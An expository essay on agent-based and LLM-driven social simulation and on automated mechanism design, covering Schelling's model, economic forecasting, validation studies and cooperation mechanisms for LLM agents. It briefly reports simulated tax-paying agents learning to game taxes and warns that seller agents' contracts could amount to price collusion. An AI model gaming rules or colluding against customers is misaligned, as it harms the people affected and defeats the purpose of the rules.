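The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is the best-known agent-based model. In it, households of two kinds live on a board of squares, and a household with too few neighbors of its own kind moves to an empty square. A smaller version, in which households trade places, is simple enough to work through by hand.

Six households of kind A and six of kind B live around a circular street, so house 12 is next to house 1. To build the model, we have to decide who counts as a neighbor, what satisfies a household and what an unsatisfied household does. Here, each household has four neighbors, two on each side, and is satisfied if at least two of them are of its own kind. The model picks an unsatisfied A and an unsatisfied B at random, and they trade houses.

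| Step | Houses 1 to 12 | Unsatisfied houses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | none |
| 3 and 4 swap by chance | A B B A A B A B A B A B | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| 1 and 6 trade | B B B A A A A B A B A B | 8, 11 |
| 8 and 11 trade | B B B A A A A A A B B B | none |

Every household on a mixed street starts with exactly two neighbors of its own kind, so nobody wants to move. Then two households swap places for some unrelated reason, and after two more trades the street is split into two blocks, one of each kind. The average share of a household's neighbors that are its own kind has risen from 50 to 75 percent.

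The mixed street and the divided street are both equilibria. After the chance swap, the model could have picked any of four pairs to trade. If houses 3 and 4 trade back, the street is perfectly mixed again, while each of the other three trades divides it into two blocks. Even someone who knew everything about these households could predict only a 75 percent chance that the street would divide. A single run would show only one of the two outcomes. Modelers also vary the assumptions. If households need only one neighbor of their own kind, the chance swap leaves nobody unsatisfied and the street stays mixed.

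To represent a real street, the modeler also has to calibrate the model, or set its numbers from data. A census gives the number of households of each kind. The number of similar neighbors people want is harder to observe, so the modeler might survey people, or try different values until the model reproduces the segregation in some past year. If the modeler fits the value this way, a proper test needs data from another year or city.

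### Many rules for one pattern

Suppose instead that nobody on the street cares who lives next door, but the only bank lends to As for houses 4 to 9 and to Bs for the rest. The street ends up with the same two blocks. An official who sees only the final map cannot tell which process produced it, and the remedies are different. Persuading households to accept one similar neighbor out of four would keep the street mixed in Schelling's model, but would change nothing if the bank's lending rule were the cause.

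Critics have made this complaint about Schelling's model itself. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that the model seemed to present segregation as a natural result of mutual dislike and left out explanations such as structural racism and redlining (lenders refusing to serve certain districts). An agent-based model can show that a set of rules is enough to produce a pattern, but other rules may produce it too.

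Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, object that researchers often test LLM simulations only for resemblance to real behavior and then use them to try out interventions. They illustrate the problem with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales multiply numbers correctly but don't explain how people multiply. They accept that such a model may be good enough for prediction where its users can check it against outcomes. A new policy has no outcomes yet, so users need another reason to believe that the causes in the model are the real ones.

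### The Lucas critique

A model that has the causes right can still fail when the policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the behavior economists measure in past data depends on the policy at the time, because people act on what they expect the government to do. In some periods, for example, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. But if a government kept raising inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages and prices in advance, so the extra jobs would not last.

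The same problem affects any agent whose rule comes from data collected under an old policy. One remedy is to model how people form expectations, so that their behavior can change with the policy. LLM agents can read a description of the new policy and reason about it, but it is far from certain that this gives them an advantage. Several of the models Bin Tareaf tested kept playing a familiar game in the familiar way after the payoffs had changed.

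### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Economists have tested rule-based models most thoroughly at forecasting national economies. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the idea back to Bergmann's 1974 model of the United States, and describes a recent model of Austria as the most influential so far. The Austrian model, presented in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023), has one agent for each of the country's nearly nine million people, plus agents for firms. Most of its numbers come directly from official statistics. Its agents follow simple rules and predict growth and inflation by extending recent trends.

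Poledna and colleagues set the model to match the Austrian economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019. From each starting point they ran it 500 times, up to three years ahead, and averaged the runs. They compared these forecasts with those of four other models. An autoregression predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's growth alone, using two estimated numbers. A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same with eight economic series at once. A vector error correction model (VECM) is a VAR that also assumes that some of the series keep a stable long-run relationship. A DSGE model, the type that central banks commonly use, assumes that households and firms plan ahead rationally. The table gives the typical error in predicting the level of GDP, in percent.

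| Forecast | Agent-based | Autoregression | VAR | VECM | DSGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter ahead | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 1 year ahead | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 2 years ahead | 2.19 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 |
| 3 years ahead | 2.97 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 |

The agent-based model's error was about half the VAR's at three years, but its forecasts were no better than the autoregression's. Neither difference is statistically significant for GDP. The VECM had the smallest errors throughout, roughly 30 to 40 percent below the agent-based model's from one year ahead onward. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge that simple autoregressions are hard to beat and that VARs tend to forecast badly.

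Most earlier agent-based models did not forecast at all, so matching an autoregression and a DSGE model was a real achievement. Researchers can also use the model to study questions that they cannot study with a two-number formula, such as which industries a lockdown would hurt. But its record on GDP is not evidence that those more detailed results are right. No one could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because the tables of trade between Austrian industries come out four or five years late. All the models in the comparison used revised data.

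The Lucas critique applies to parts of the model too. The agents update their forecasts as the economy changes, but they spend a fixed share of their income on consumption, about 94 percent in the version for late 2010. Real households might save much of a one-off payment and spend most of a permanent raise, so the model could overstate the effect of a temporary tax rebate.

A much simpler model with very different rules forecasts the same economy. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) uses about 2,000 agents who form no expectations. Firms start up when there is unmet demand and close when they run out of money. In five years without a crisis, the model's forecasts of Austrian growth were off by an average of 0.42 percentage points, close to the 0.48 that Jaraiz gives for the best professional forecaster. Over all nine years the average error was 1.22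 points, so it was about 2.2 points in the other four. A forecaster does not know in advance which years will be free of crises. With the same rules, the forecasts were too high by an average of 3.7 points for Germany and 2.8 for France.

Two models with conflicting accounts of how people behave both track Austrian growth fairly well in ordinary years. They could easily predict different effects for a policy that works through expectations, such as a promise to keep interest rates low, and we could not tell which to believe from their records on growth.

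Investment is harder to forecast than consumption. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the Austrian model and predicts consumption well for 2015 to 2018, but none of the models it compares predicts investment well. Investment is closer to a coordination problem than consumption is, because a firm considering a new factory has to guess whether other firms and their workers will spend enough to buy what it makes.

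### How researchers check generative models

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on generative agent-based models, found through a search in March 2025. They included only simulations in which agents affect one another and the aim is to reproduce human social behavior.

The papers' checks fall into five kinds. Researchers asked people or another LLM whether the behavior looked plausible, compared the results with a well-known social pattern, with an earlier model or with human data, or tested whether the model was internally consistent. Well-known patterns were a main check in 14 papers, human data in 12 and judgments of plausibility in 12, and some papers used more than one. A match with a well-known pattern is weak evidence because the LLM's training data may have described the pattern, the same objection Barrie and Törnberg raised about the naming game.

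Larooij and Törnberg judged these checks by operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. In practice, they looked at whether a check tested the behavior the model is supposed to explain, used evidence from real people, and gave results that held up over repeated runs. A model of how a social media algorithm spreads posts should therefore be shown to reproduce how people share posts, not just to have agents that write convincing ones.

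Few papers met this standard. Fifteen of the 35 relied entirely on subjective checks, some of which used an LLM to grade an LLM. Most reported a single run, which on Schelling's street could have shown either outcome. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that LLMs probably make validation harder. Schelling's model is useful because anyone can understand how it works, and a well-tested forecasting model is useful even if nobody can. Generative models are currently neither easy to understand nor well tested, though Larooij and Törnberg think they could help researchers develop ideas at an early stage.

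Cost is part of the problem. At mid-2025 prices, a run of 100 steps, with 100 agents each interacting ten times per step, cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost about $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the better one. The paper puts the second figure at half a million dollars, which appears to be an error. A rule-based model of this size would cost almost nothing to run.

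One person classified all 35 papers, so there was no second classification to compare. Larooij and Törnberg think this matters little because sorting methods into categories requires little interpretation. That is reasonable for the counts, but less convincing for the judgments of whether each check suited its model's purpose.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half had checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that did check found too little variation. In that case, the paper recommends that researchers claim only to have reproduced broad patterns in a group. Unrealistic agents can still reproduce some group patterns. For example, an LLM version of Schelling's model produced segregation. But they may get other outcomes wrong, such as whether the crowd in Granovetter's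 model riots.

### Predicting responses to pandemic rules

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), of the consulting firm PwC, simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates would respond to COVID-19 restrictions and compared the simulation with later behavior. They wrote ten personas and gave an LLM each persona, the date and a score for how strict the rules were. The LLM estimated how likely the persona was to go to work, visit a park and so on. The researchers averaged the ten answers and converted them into predicted changes in visits, using a separate linear formula for each of six types of place.

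They fitted those formulas to Google's phone location data from April 2020 to March 2021 and tested the predictions on ten dates after September 2021. For comparison, they trained a conventional machine-learning model on past restrictions. The errors below are in percentage points, measured against how busy each type of place was before the pandemic.

| Type of place | Conventional model | LLM simulation |
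|---|---|---|
| Retail and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Grocery and pharmacy | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Koaik and colleagues report that the simulation improved on the conventional model by 20.7 percent on average, but it had the lower error in only three of six categories. The average depends heavily on workplaces, where the conventional model failed badly. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error is higher than the conventional model's, at 29.4 points compared with 24.9. They also list an even simpler baseline, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today, but report no results for it.

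Koaik and colleagues deserve credit for testing on a later period, which few researchers in this field do. The test is still easier than a real forecast, because the LLM had the date and its training data very probably covered the pandemic. The personas also answered separately, with no information about what anyone else was doing, so the simulation cannot show people staying home because their neighbors do. When Koaik and colleagues tried stricter and looser rules for one day in April 2020, they checked only that the answers moved in a sensible direction.

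### An LLM as mayor

LLMs can also play the official who sets the rules. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, told GPT-5 nano that it was the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week the model received the latest case count and some of its own past decisions, then chose how much of the city's business to shut down. A standard set of equations simulated the disease's spread.

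Early in the simulated epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, each infected person infects on average

2 × (1 − 0.8*G*) × *b*

others, where *G* is the share of business shut down and *b* represents voluntary caution. The epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. In the first version of the city, people take no precautions of their own, so *b* is always 1 and the mayor has to shut down more than 62.5 percent of business. In the second, *b* = 1/(1 + 0.0005*C*), where *C* is the number of recent daily cases. At 2,000 cases a day *b* is one half, and people's own caution stops the growth without any shutdown.

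The LLM mayor tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. Adding a paragraph to the prompt about how infections, caution and restrictions affect one another cut the year's cases by about a third in both versions. Averaging the decisions of ten copies of the mayor raised cases by about a third in the first version when the prompt lacked this paragraph, but roughly halved cases when the prompt included it.

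Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan call the mayor's reactions humanlike, but they did not fit them to real decisions or compare them with any. A one-line rule that links closures to cases would react in much the same way. They also measured success by infections and prediction errors and left out the economic harm of closures, although they had told the mayor to protect the economy. A mayor who closed everything for a year would therefore have scored well on infections. Their 80 runs show that a short explanation can change an LLM's policy a great deal, which is useful to know before asking one for advice. The runs are not evidence of how a real mayor would act or how a real public would respond.

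### Emptying a stadium

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency team. The researchers first simulated 100 students spreading rumors online during a lockdown. The officials doubted the simulation's value because they had no way to check it against real events. The researchers then switched to simulating the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, an annual event that anyone can watch.

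The final version had about 13,000 agents. An LLM chose where each agent would try to go and what it told its friends and family, while written rules moved the agents through the stadium and kept them from walking through each other. The researchers watched the 2025 ceremony and saw the worst congestion near the family seating, where graduates went to find their relatives. Their simulation had included only students, so they added families. The officials then agreed that the simulation matched an ordinary exit, which takes about 20 minutes.

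Li and colleagues had just used the same ceremony to correct the model, so this was not an independent test. The ceremony also involved no emergency, and fear could change how people move and whom they listen to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on this.

In simulated severe weather, opening an unused exit let 80 percent of the crowd leave in 23 percent less time. Moving the volunteers who direct the crowd made little difference, although an earlier version of the simulation had led officials to think hard about where volunteers should stand. The university put the exit through a feasibility review. Officials adopted proposals to train volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones and to write separate procedures for different emergencies. They had already used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers.

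Nobody has tested whether these changes make people safer. It is also unclear how much the LLM contributed to the result about the exit. A rule-based model with the same stadium and families might have produced the same result, but Li and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### The defenders' case

Li and colleagues argue that their simulation, which they do not present as a forecast, helped because officials could look at it and say what was wrong. One official noticed that every agent moved at the same speed and asked about people who need a ramp. Nobody had mentioned this in the earlier interviews. An unrealistic simulation can bring out knowledge that experts have but do not think to mention, even if its predictions are worthless.

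Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*. They think LLM agents are useful in interactive simulations and in "serious games", which people play for training or to explore a problem, but are much warier of using them to explain or predict. They also favor hybrids that add LLMs to established rule-based models, so that researchers can still trace why most things in the simulation happen.

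Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built such a hybrid to study how AI companies respond to benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models. LLMs play the companies, funders and regulators, while consumers follow written rules. The researchers can replace the LLMs' decisions with written rules, which lets them run the simulation many more times and see which results depend on the LLMs. In the simulation, keeping a benchmark's details secret usually brought its scores closer to user satisfaction, but for a few benchmarks it moved them further apart. The researchers present this finding as a hypothesis to test.

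Simulations can also help officials find failures they had overlooked. If simulated families block an aisle, for example, the team can measure the real aisle. But a simulation in which nothing goes wrong is poor evidence of safety. Taillandier and colleagues warn that developers train commercial LLMs to be helpful and harmless, so the agents may avoid the conflict and aggression that a planner most needs to see.

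### Which coordination questions these models can answer

Agent-based models are best at working out what follows from a given set of choices. One official pointed out that relatives who do not know the campus would need a landmark, such as the goalposts, to find each other after the ceremony. If most families head for the goalposts, a simulation can estimate whether they will block an exit, because that depends mainly on space and walking speed, which the team can check. It can also show how many families would have to go elsewhere to clear the route.

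LLMs often get questions about focal points wrong, so asking 50 families whether they would meet at the goalposts would be cheaper and more reliable than simulating their choice. The university could also announce a meeting place, using the simulation to pick one that keeps the exits clear. It would then need to know whether people hear the announcement and expect their relatives to follow it, and a drill would test this better than another simulation.

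## Automated mechanism design

The university's emergency officials used their simulation to compare exits and procedures that somebody had already thought of. In automated mechanism design, a computer searches for the rules. The search relies on a model of behavior, which may come from economic theory, simulated agents or records of how people have played.

### Two neighbors and a well

Suppose two neighbors could dig a shared well that costs 90. The well is worth either 80 or 20 to each of them, with equal probability, and each knows only their own value. If both have the high value, digging produces a gain of 160 − 90 = 70. If only one does, the gain is 10, and if neither does, digging loses 50. If both knew both values, they would dig unless both values were low, for an expected gain of ¼ × 70 + ½ × 10 = 22.5. But if a neighbor's payment depends on the value they state, they have a reason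 to say 20.

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, sets out the general problem, which looks like this once we include the cost of the well. Let *θ* be the combination of everyone's true values, which economists call types, and let *P*(*θ*) be its probability. A mechanism takes the reported types and returns an outcome *f*(*θ*) and a payment *p*ᵢ(*θ*) from each person *i*. The computer chooses *f* and *p* to maximize

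sum over all *θ* of *P*(*θ*) × [total value of *f*(*θ*) − its cost]

while meeting these conditions for every *θ*:

- Budget balance: the payments add up to the cost of the outcome.
- Voluntary participation: nobody pays more than the outcome is worth to them.
- Strategy-proofness: nobody can do better by reporting a false type, whatever the others report.

Under another possible rule, the neighbors dig whenever at least one of them says 80. A neighbor who values the well at 20 will pay at most 20. If both value it at 80, A could say 20 instead, and they would still dig and A would pay at most 20. A will therefore tell the truth only if it costs no more than 20, and the same goes for B. Together they would pay at most 40 towards a well that costs 90, so no set of payments makes this rule work.

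The computer therefore has to give something up. These are the rules it would be choosing between.

| Rule | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Dig whenever it is worthwhile (impossible) | 22.5 |
| Dig if both say 80; if only one does, dig with probability 7/12 | 20.4 |
| Dig if A says 80; A pays 70 and B pays 20 | 20 |
| Dig only if both say 80; each pays 45 | 17.5 |

The lottery is the best rule that meets all the conditions. When both neighbors have the high value, each pays 45 and gains 35. A neighbor who lied would pay only 20 and gain 60, but only with probability 7/12, so the expected gain is also 35. If that probability were any higher, a neighbor would expect to gain more by lying than by telling the truth. If the neighbors refuse to leave a well to chance, the best rule is to let one of them decide.

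### Computing the best rules

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) first treated this as a computing problem. Economists already had general mechanisms that work for almost any set of values. In the best known, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. This makes honest reporting each person's best strategy, but the payments may not cover the cost. For the well, each neighbor would pay 10 when both values are high, and an outsider would have to pay the other 70.

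VCG payments can also be too high. In an example from Conitzer's lecture slides, *Automated mechanism design*, a divorcing couple must decide which of them gets a painting or whether it goes to a museum. VCG always picks the outcome with the highest total value, but its payments reduce what the couple is left with from 5,728 to 5,136 on average. A mechanism computed for this one couple can trade a slightly worse choice of outcome for smaller payments.

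By the revelation principle, the computer only needs to search mechanisms in which people report their preferences truthfully. Any mechanism in which people lie can be made truthful by giving each person a helper, who asks for their true preferences and then makes whatever strategic report would serve them best. People have no reason to lie to their helpers, so the original mechanism and the helpers together form a truthful mechanism with the same result.

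Conitzer and Sandholm asked how hard it is to find the best mechanism without payments. If the mechanism may use lotteries, the unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each combination of reports. The goal and all the conditions are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If the mechanism has to pick one outcome for certain, the problem is NP-complete even with two people. No known method solves every large NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. So lotteries make the search easier, and as with the well, they sometimes give a better result. But Conitzer points out that people would not accept them in many real applications. He asks whether there is a fast way to find the best mechanism without lotteries when payments have to balance, a question he first wrote up in 2015.

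*Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* describes the first experiments. The software produced new mechanisms for divorce settlements and public goods, and rediscovered the economist Roger Myerson's auction, which maximizes a seller's revenue from a single item. These results are optimal for the stated preferences and probabilities. But a linear program needs a separate set of unknowns for every combination of types, and with ten people and ten possible types each, there are ten billion combinations.

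For larger problems, researchers have trained neural networks to find good mechanisms without listing every case. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) introduced RegretNet, a network that takes in bids and returns the winners and their payments. Training rewards revenue and penalizes regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by lying. If an honest bidder expects a profit of 3.00 and the best false bid would bring 3.02, the regret is 0.02. For each batch of sample bids, training searches for the most profitable lies and then adjusts the network to make them less profitable.

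RegretNet's auctions closely match the best possible ones where theorists know them. Elsewhere, there is no proof that the network has found the best auction, since training can get stuck on one that is good but not the best. There is also no proof that bidders do best by bidding honestly. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) notes that some regret (the amount a bidder could gain by lying) remains and that RegretNet's method can only estimate it from samples, although later work found a way to calculate it exactly. The paper's alternative is to train within a family of auctions where honest bidding is always best, but this method cannot find a better auction outside the family.

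### Limits that no search can pass

More computing power cannot find a mechanism that does not exist. The lecture slides *Mechanism Design* state the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to votes without payments. If there are at least three options and any of them can win, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one voter's favorite always wins. Under any other rule, some voter will sometimes do better by lying. For example, a voter whose favorite candidate has no chance may do better by voting for their second choice.

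The theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences. Suppose a town is choosing a fine for taking too much water, and each person has an ideal fine and likes other fines less the further they are from it. The town can ask everyone for their ideal and use the median. If the median is 50 and you want 30, saying zero does not lower it, and saying 60 could raise it but not lower it, so you gain nothing by lying. Conitzer and Sandholm see this as an advantage of automated design, since a mechanism built for one setting only has to work for the preferences that occur there.

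Mechanisms that use payments have a different limit. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them, when either might value it more. They proved that if taking part is voluntary, nobody subsidizes the trade and honesty is an equilibrium, no mechanism can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the item more.

The well has the same difficulty, even if honesty and taking part only have to benefit each neighbor on average. If the well is dug whenever it is worthwhile, the two neighbors will pay at most 60 on average, while the expected cost is ¾ × 90 = 67.5. An automated search cannot close that gap, but it can find the mechanism that loses the least because of it.

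### A good equilibrium and a bad one

Under the earlier rule, the neighbors dig the well only if both say 80. The rule is strategy-proof, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if each neighbor expects the other to say 20 whatever the truth, neither one's answer can change the outcome, and both may as well say 20. That is also an equilibrium, in which they never dig the well.

The lottery does not have this problem. A neighbor with the high value who expects the other to say 20 still gains 10 with probability 7/12 by telling the truth, and nothing by lying. Honesty is its only equilibrium. This matters a great deal to the neighbors, but it is a lucky side effect, because the computer only maximized the expected gain on the assumption that everyone is honest.

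The revelation principle has the same limitation, because the helpers reproduce the result of one equilibrium and the new mechanism may have others. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, distinguishes partial implementation, where at least one equilibrium gives the desired result, from full implementation, where the equilibria give the desired results and no others. A designer can also score a mechanism by its best equilibrium or by its worst. The rule that needs both neighbors to agree scores 17.5 at its best equilibrium and zero at its worst, while the lottery scores 20.4 at both.

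Designers can sometimes remove the bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, where a hare is worth 3 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, an outsider could promise 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does, and if both see this, the outsider never has to pay. But the hunters have to believe the promise and follow the reasoning. A proof cannot establish that they will, so somebody has to test the mechanism on people.

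### Sharing a fund by majority vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had a computer design a rule for sharing out the fund in a public goods game, then had people vote on it. In each of ten rounds, four players contributed to a fund, which then grew by a factor of 1.6, as in the standard game. One player, the "head", received 10 coins per round. The other three received equal amounts of at most 10 coins each.

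The three competing rules match well-known ideas of fairness. If the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each of the other three players contributes all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

| Rule | Head gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

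Equal shares encourage free riding. The second rule removes the dilemma, because everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in, but it preserves the head's advantage. The third rule rewards effort, but in this example the head gets back less than the 5 coins they contributed and may stop contributing.

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks on the records of about 4,000 people to contribute and vote as people do. They then trained a second network to design sharing rules that won more of these virtual players' votes. They tested the resulting rules on new people, added the new records to the training data and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under each of two rules, and its members then voted for one of them. A rule's share of the votes was its chance of governing a paid final game, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

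| Rival | Votes for the computed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins | 60.8% |
| In proportion to fraction of coins | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

The computed rule resembles the third rule, except that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. This disciplines free riders without destroying any money, whereas players destroy money when they pay to punish each other. The computed rule was not the favorite in the two most unequal versions of the game, where the head player received 10 coins and the others received only 2 or 4. There it got 47.4 percent of the vote against the third rule, which is not reliably different from a tie.

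The most useful comparison here is with self-interested virtual players, which learned to maximize their own earnings without any human data. The rule trained on them favored the three poorer players, who could outvote the head. When real people played, the heads stopped contributing and everyone lost, including the majority the rule was meant to please. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two computed rules did equally well. Assuming self-interest therefore did harm in all but one version of the game, and nobody could have been sure which one without testing people.

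In the version with equal coins, the computed rule also seems to have helped people find the good equilibrium. The review *Deep mechanism design* explains that returning money in proportion to contributions already makes full contribution the best choice. The computed rule paid generous players even more, presumably so that people who did not know the rule would learn it faster. It won more votes than the proportional rule.

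### Keeping a common pool alive

In the 2022 game, the fund started afresh every round. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a pool that players could exhaust. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands some of it to four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, so players have to return about 71 percent of what they receive (1/1.4 ≈ 0.71) to maintain the pool. If the pool reaches zero, the game is effectively over.

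The researchers again trained virtual players on human records, this time from games with a range of simple rules. They then trained a manager to maximize the total that the virtual players kept. In the first test, 160 groups of people played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four managers. The pool lasted to the end in only 5 percent of groups with equal handouts, 60 percent with handouts proportional to what each player had last returned, and 30 percent with an even mix of the two. Under proportional handouts, no group whose pool lasted still had all four players taking part, because anyone who returned nothing once received nothing from then on.

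The trained manager sustained the pool in 65 percent of groups, and in more than half of those, all four players were still taking part. Players earned about two and a half times as much as under proportional handouts, and their earnings were more equal. When players returned nothing, the manager cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was also more generous to everyone when the pool was full.

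Koster and colleagues used these observations to write a simple rule. The manager gives equal shares a weight of (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool, and gives proportional shares the rest. Equal shares have all the weight when the pool is full, 32 percent at 190 units, 10 percent at 180 and almost none at 150. In a second experiment, people earned about as much under this rule as under the trained manager, and their earnings were more equal. People later earned slightly more under a retrained manager than under the rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

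Players clearly preferred the simple rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. But the comparison was uneven, because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked and gave only the trained manager's aim, which was to make everyone as much money as possible. Players might have rated the trained manager higher with a better explanation, though it may not have been possible to write one.

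The virtual players correctly predicted how people would respond to the simple rule, even though they had not been trained on any games that used it. This is better evidence about a new institution than most simulations provide. But the rule was a blend of equal and proportional handouts, and the training data contained many fixed blends of the two. The virtual players also predicted that games under the first trained manager would last 271 rounds on average, but nobody has tested that prediction.

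In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained manager and fell under proportional handouts, so the benefit did not depend on players being new to the game. All the participants came from the UK and the US, and they could not talk to each other. They also needed the manager's permission to take from the pool. Fishers can usually take fish without anyone's permission, and controlling who gets what already solves a large part of the problem of the commons.

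### Simulated taxpayers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, did not use human records in the same way. They trained a planner to set taxes and simulated workers to earn as much as they could after tax, allowing for the effort of work. Training is unstable when both sides keep adapting to each other, so the workers first practiced under random taxes. The planner found the best income tax in a simple economy where economists can calculate it. In a more complex economy, where workers moved around and specialized, the planner achieved a better balance of equality and output than the existing tax formulas it was compared with, even though the workers learned to game the taxes.

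Since the workers adapt to each new tax, the method partly answers the Lucas critique. But the workers can respond only in ways the model allows. If real taxpayers can move abroad and simulated ones cannot, the computed top rate may be far too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage also depends on how the researchers defined social welfare. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up study, describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world.

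Matching a known formula shows that the search works when the model is right, but it is not evidence of how people would respond. For example, the rule trained on Koster's self-interested virtual players was well designed for them, but real players did not behave that way.

### Mechanisms for AI agents

That objection does not apply when the participants will be AI agents. Companies already use LLM agents to buy, sell and negotiate. Someone designing rules for these agents can experiment on LLMs directly, because they are the population the rules will govern.

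*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting such agents to cooperate. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, each told to maximize its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by naming a slightly lower price than their partner. Without any mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected.

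The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, or change partners and see each new partner's record. They could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and is better if the other player also delegates. A good contract transfers 2 points from a lone defector to the cooperator. The defector then has 1 and the cooperator 2, so once both players have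 signed, each does best by cooperating.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, full records, mediation and contracts can all make cooperation an equilibrium in these games, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue. They also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each mechanism. An agent that expects its partner to defect without delegating to the mediator gets 1 point whether it delegates or not, and an agent that expects its partner to reject the contract gains nothing by accepting it. The experiment therefore tests which equilibrium the agents reach. Payoffs in the table are rescaled so that 0 is the average when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after better-scoring models have gradually replaced the others in a simulated population.

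| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's record, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The theorem treats full records and contracts alike, yet contracts recovered 80 percent of the possible gain and full records 23 percent. First moves explain part of the difference. When agents changed partners, most models defected at least half the time on their first move in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Agents then defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected, so early defection was hard to reverse. Surprisingly, they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

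Once two agents have signed a contract, neither has to guess what the other will do. But contracts depend on agents that can write and understand them. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and a small Qwen model to hunt stag together. A contract can also favor the better negotiator. One Gemini model averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

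The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the result for any one combination. They also warn that the same tools could support collusion. A contract between sellers' agents to keep prices high would look like successful cooperation in this benchmark, even though it would harm customers.

### Letting an AI agent do the design

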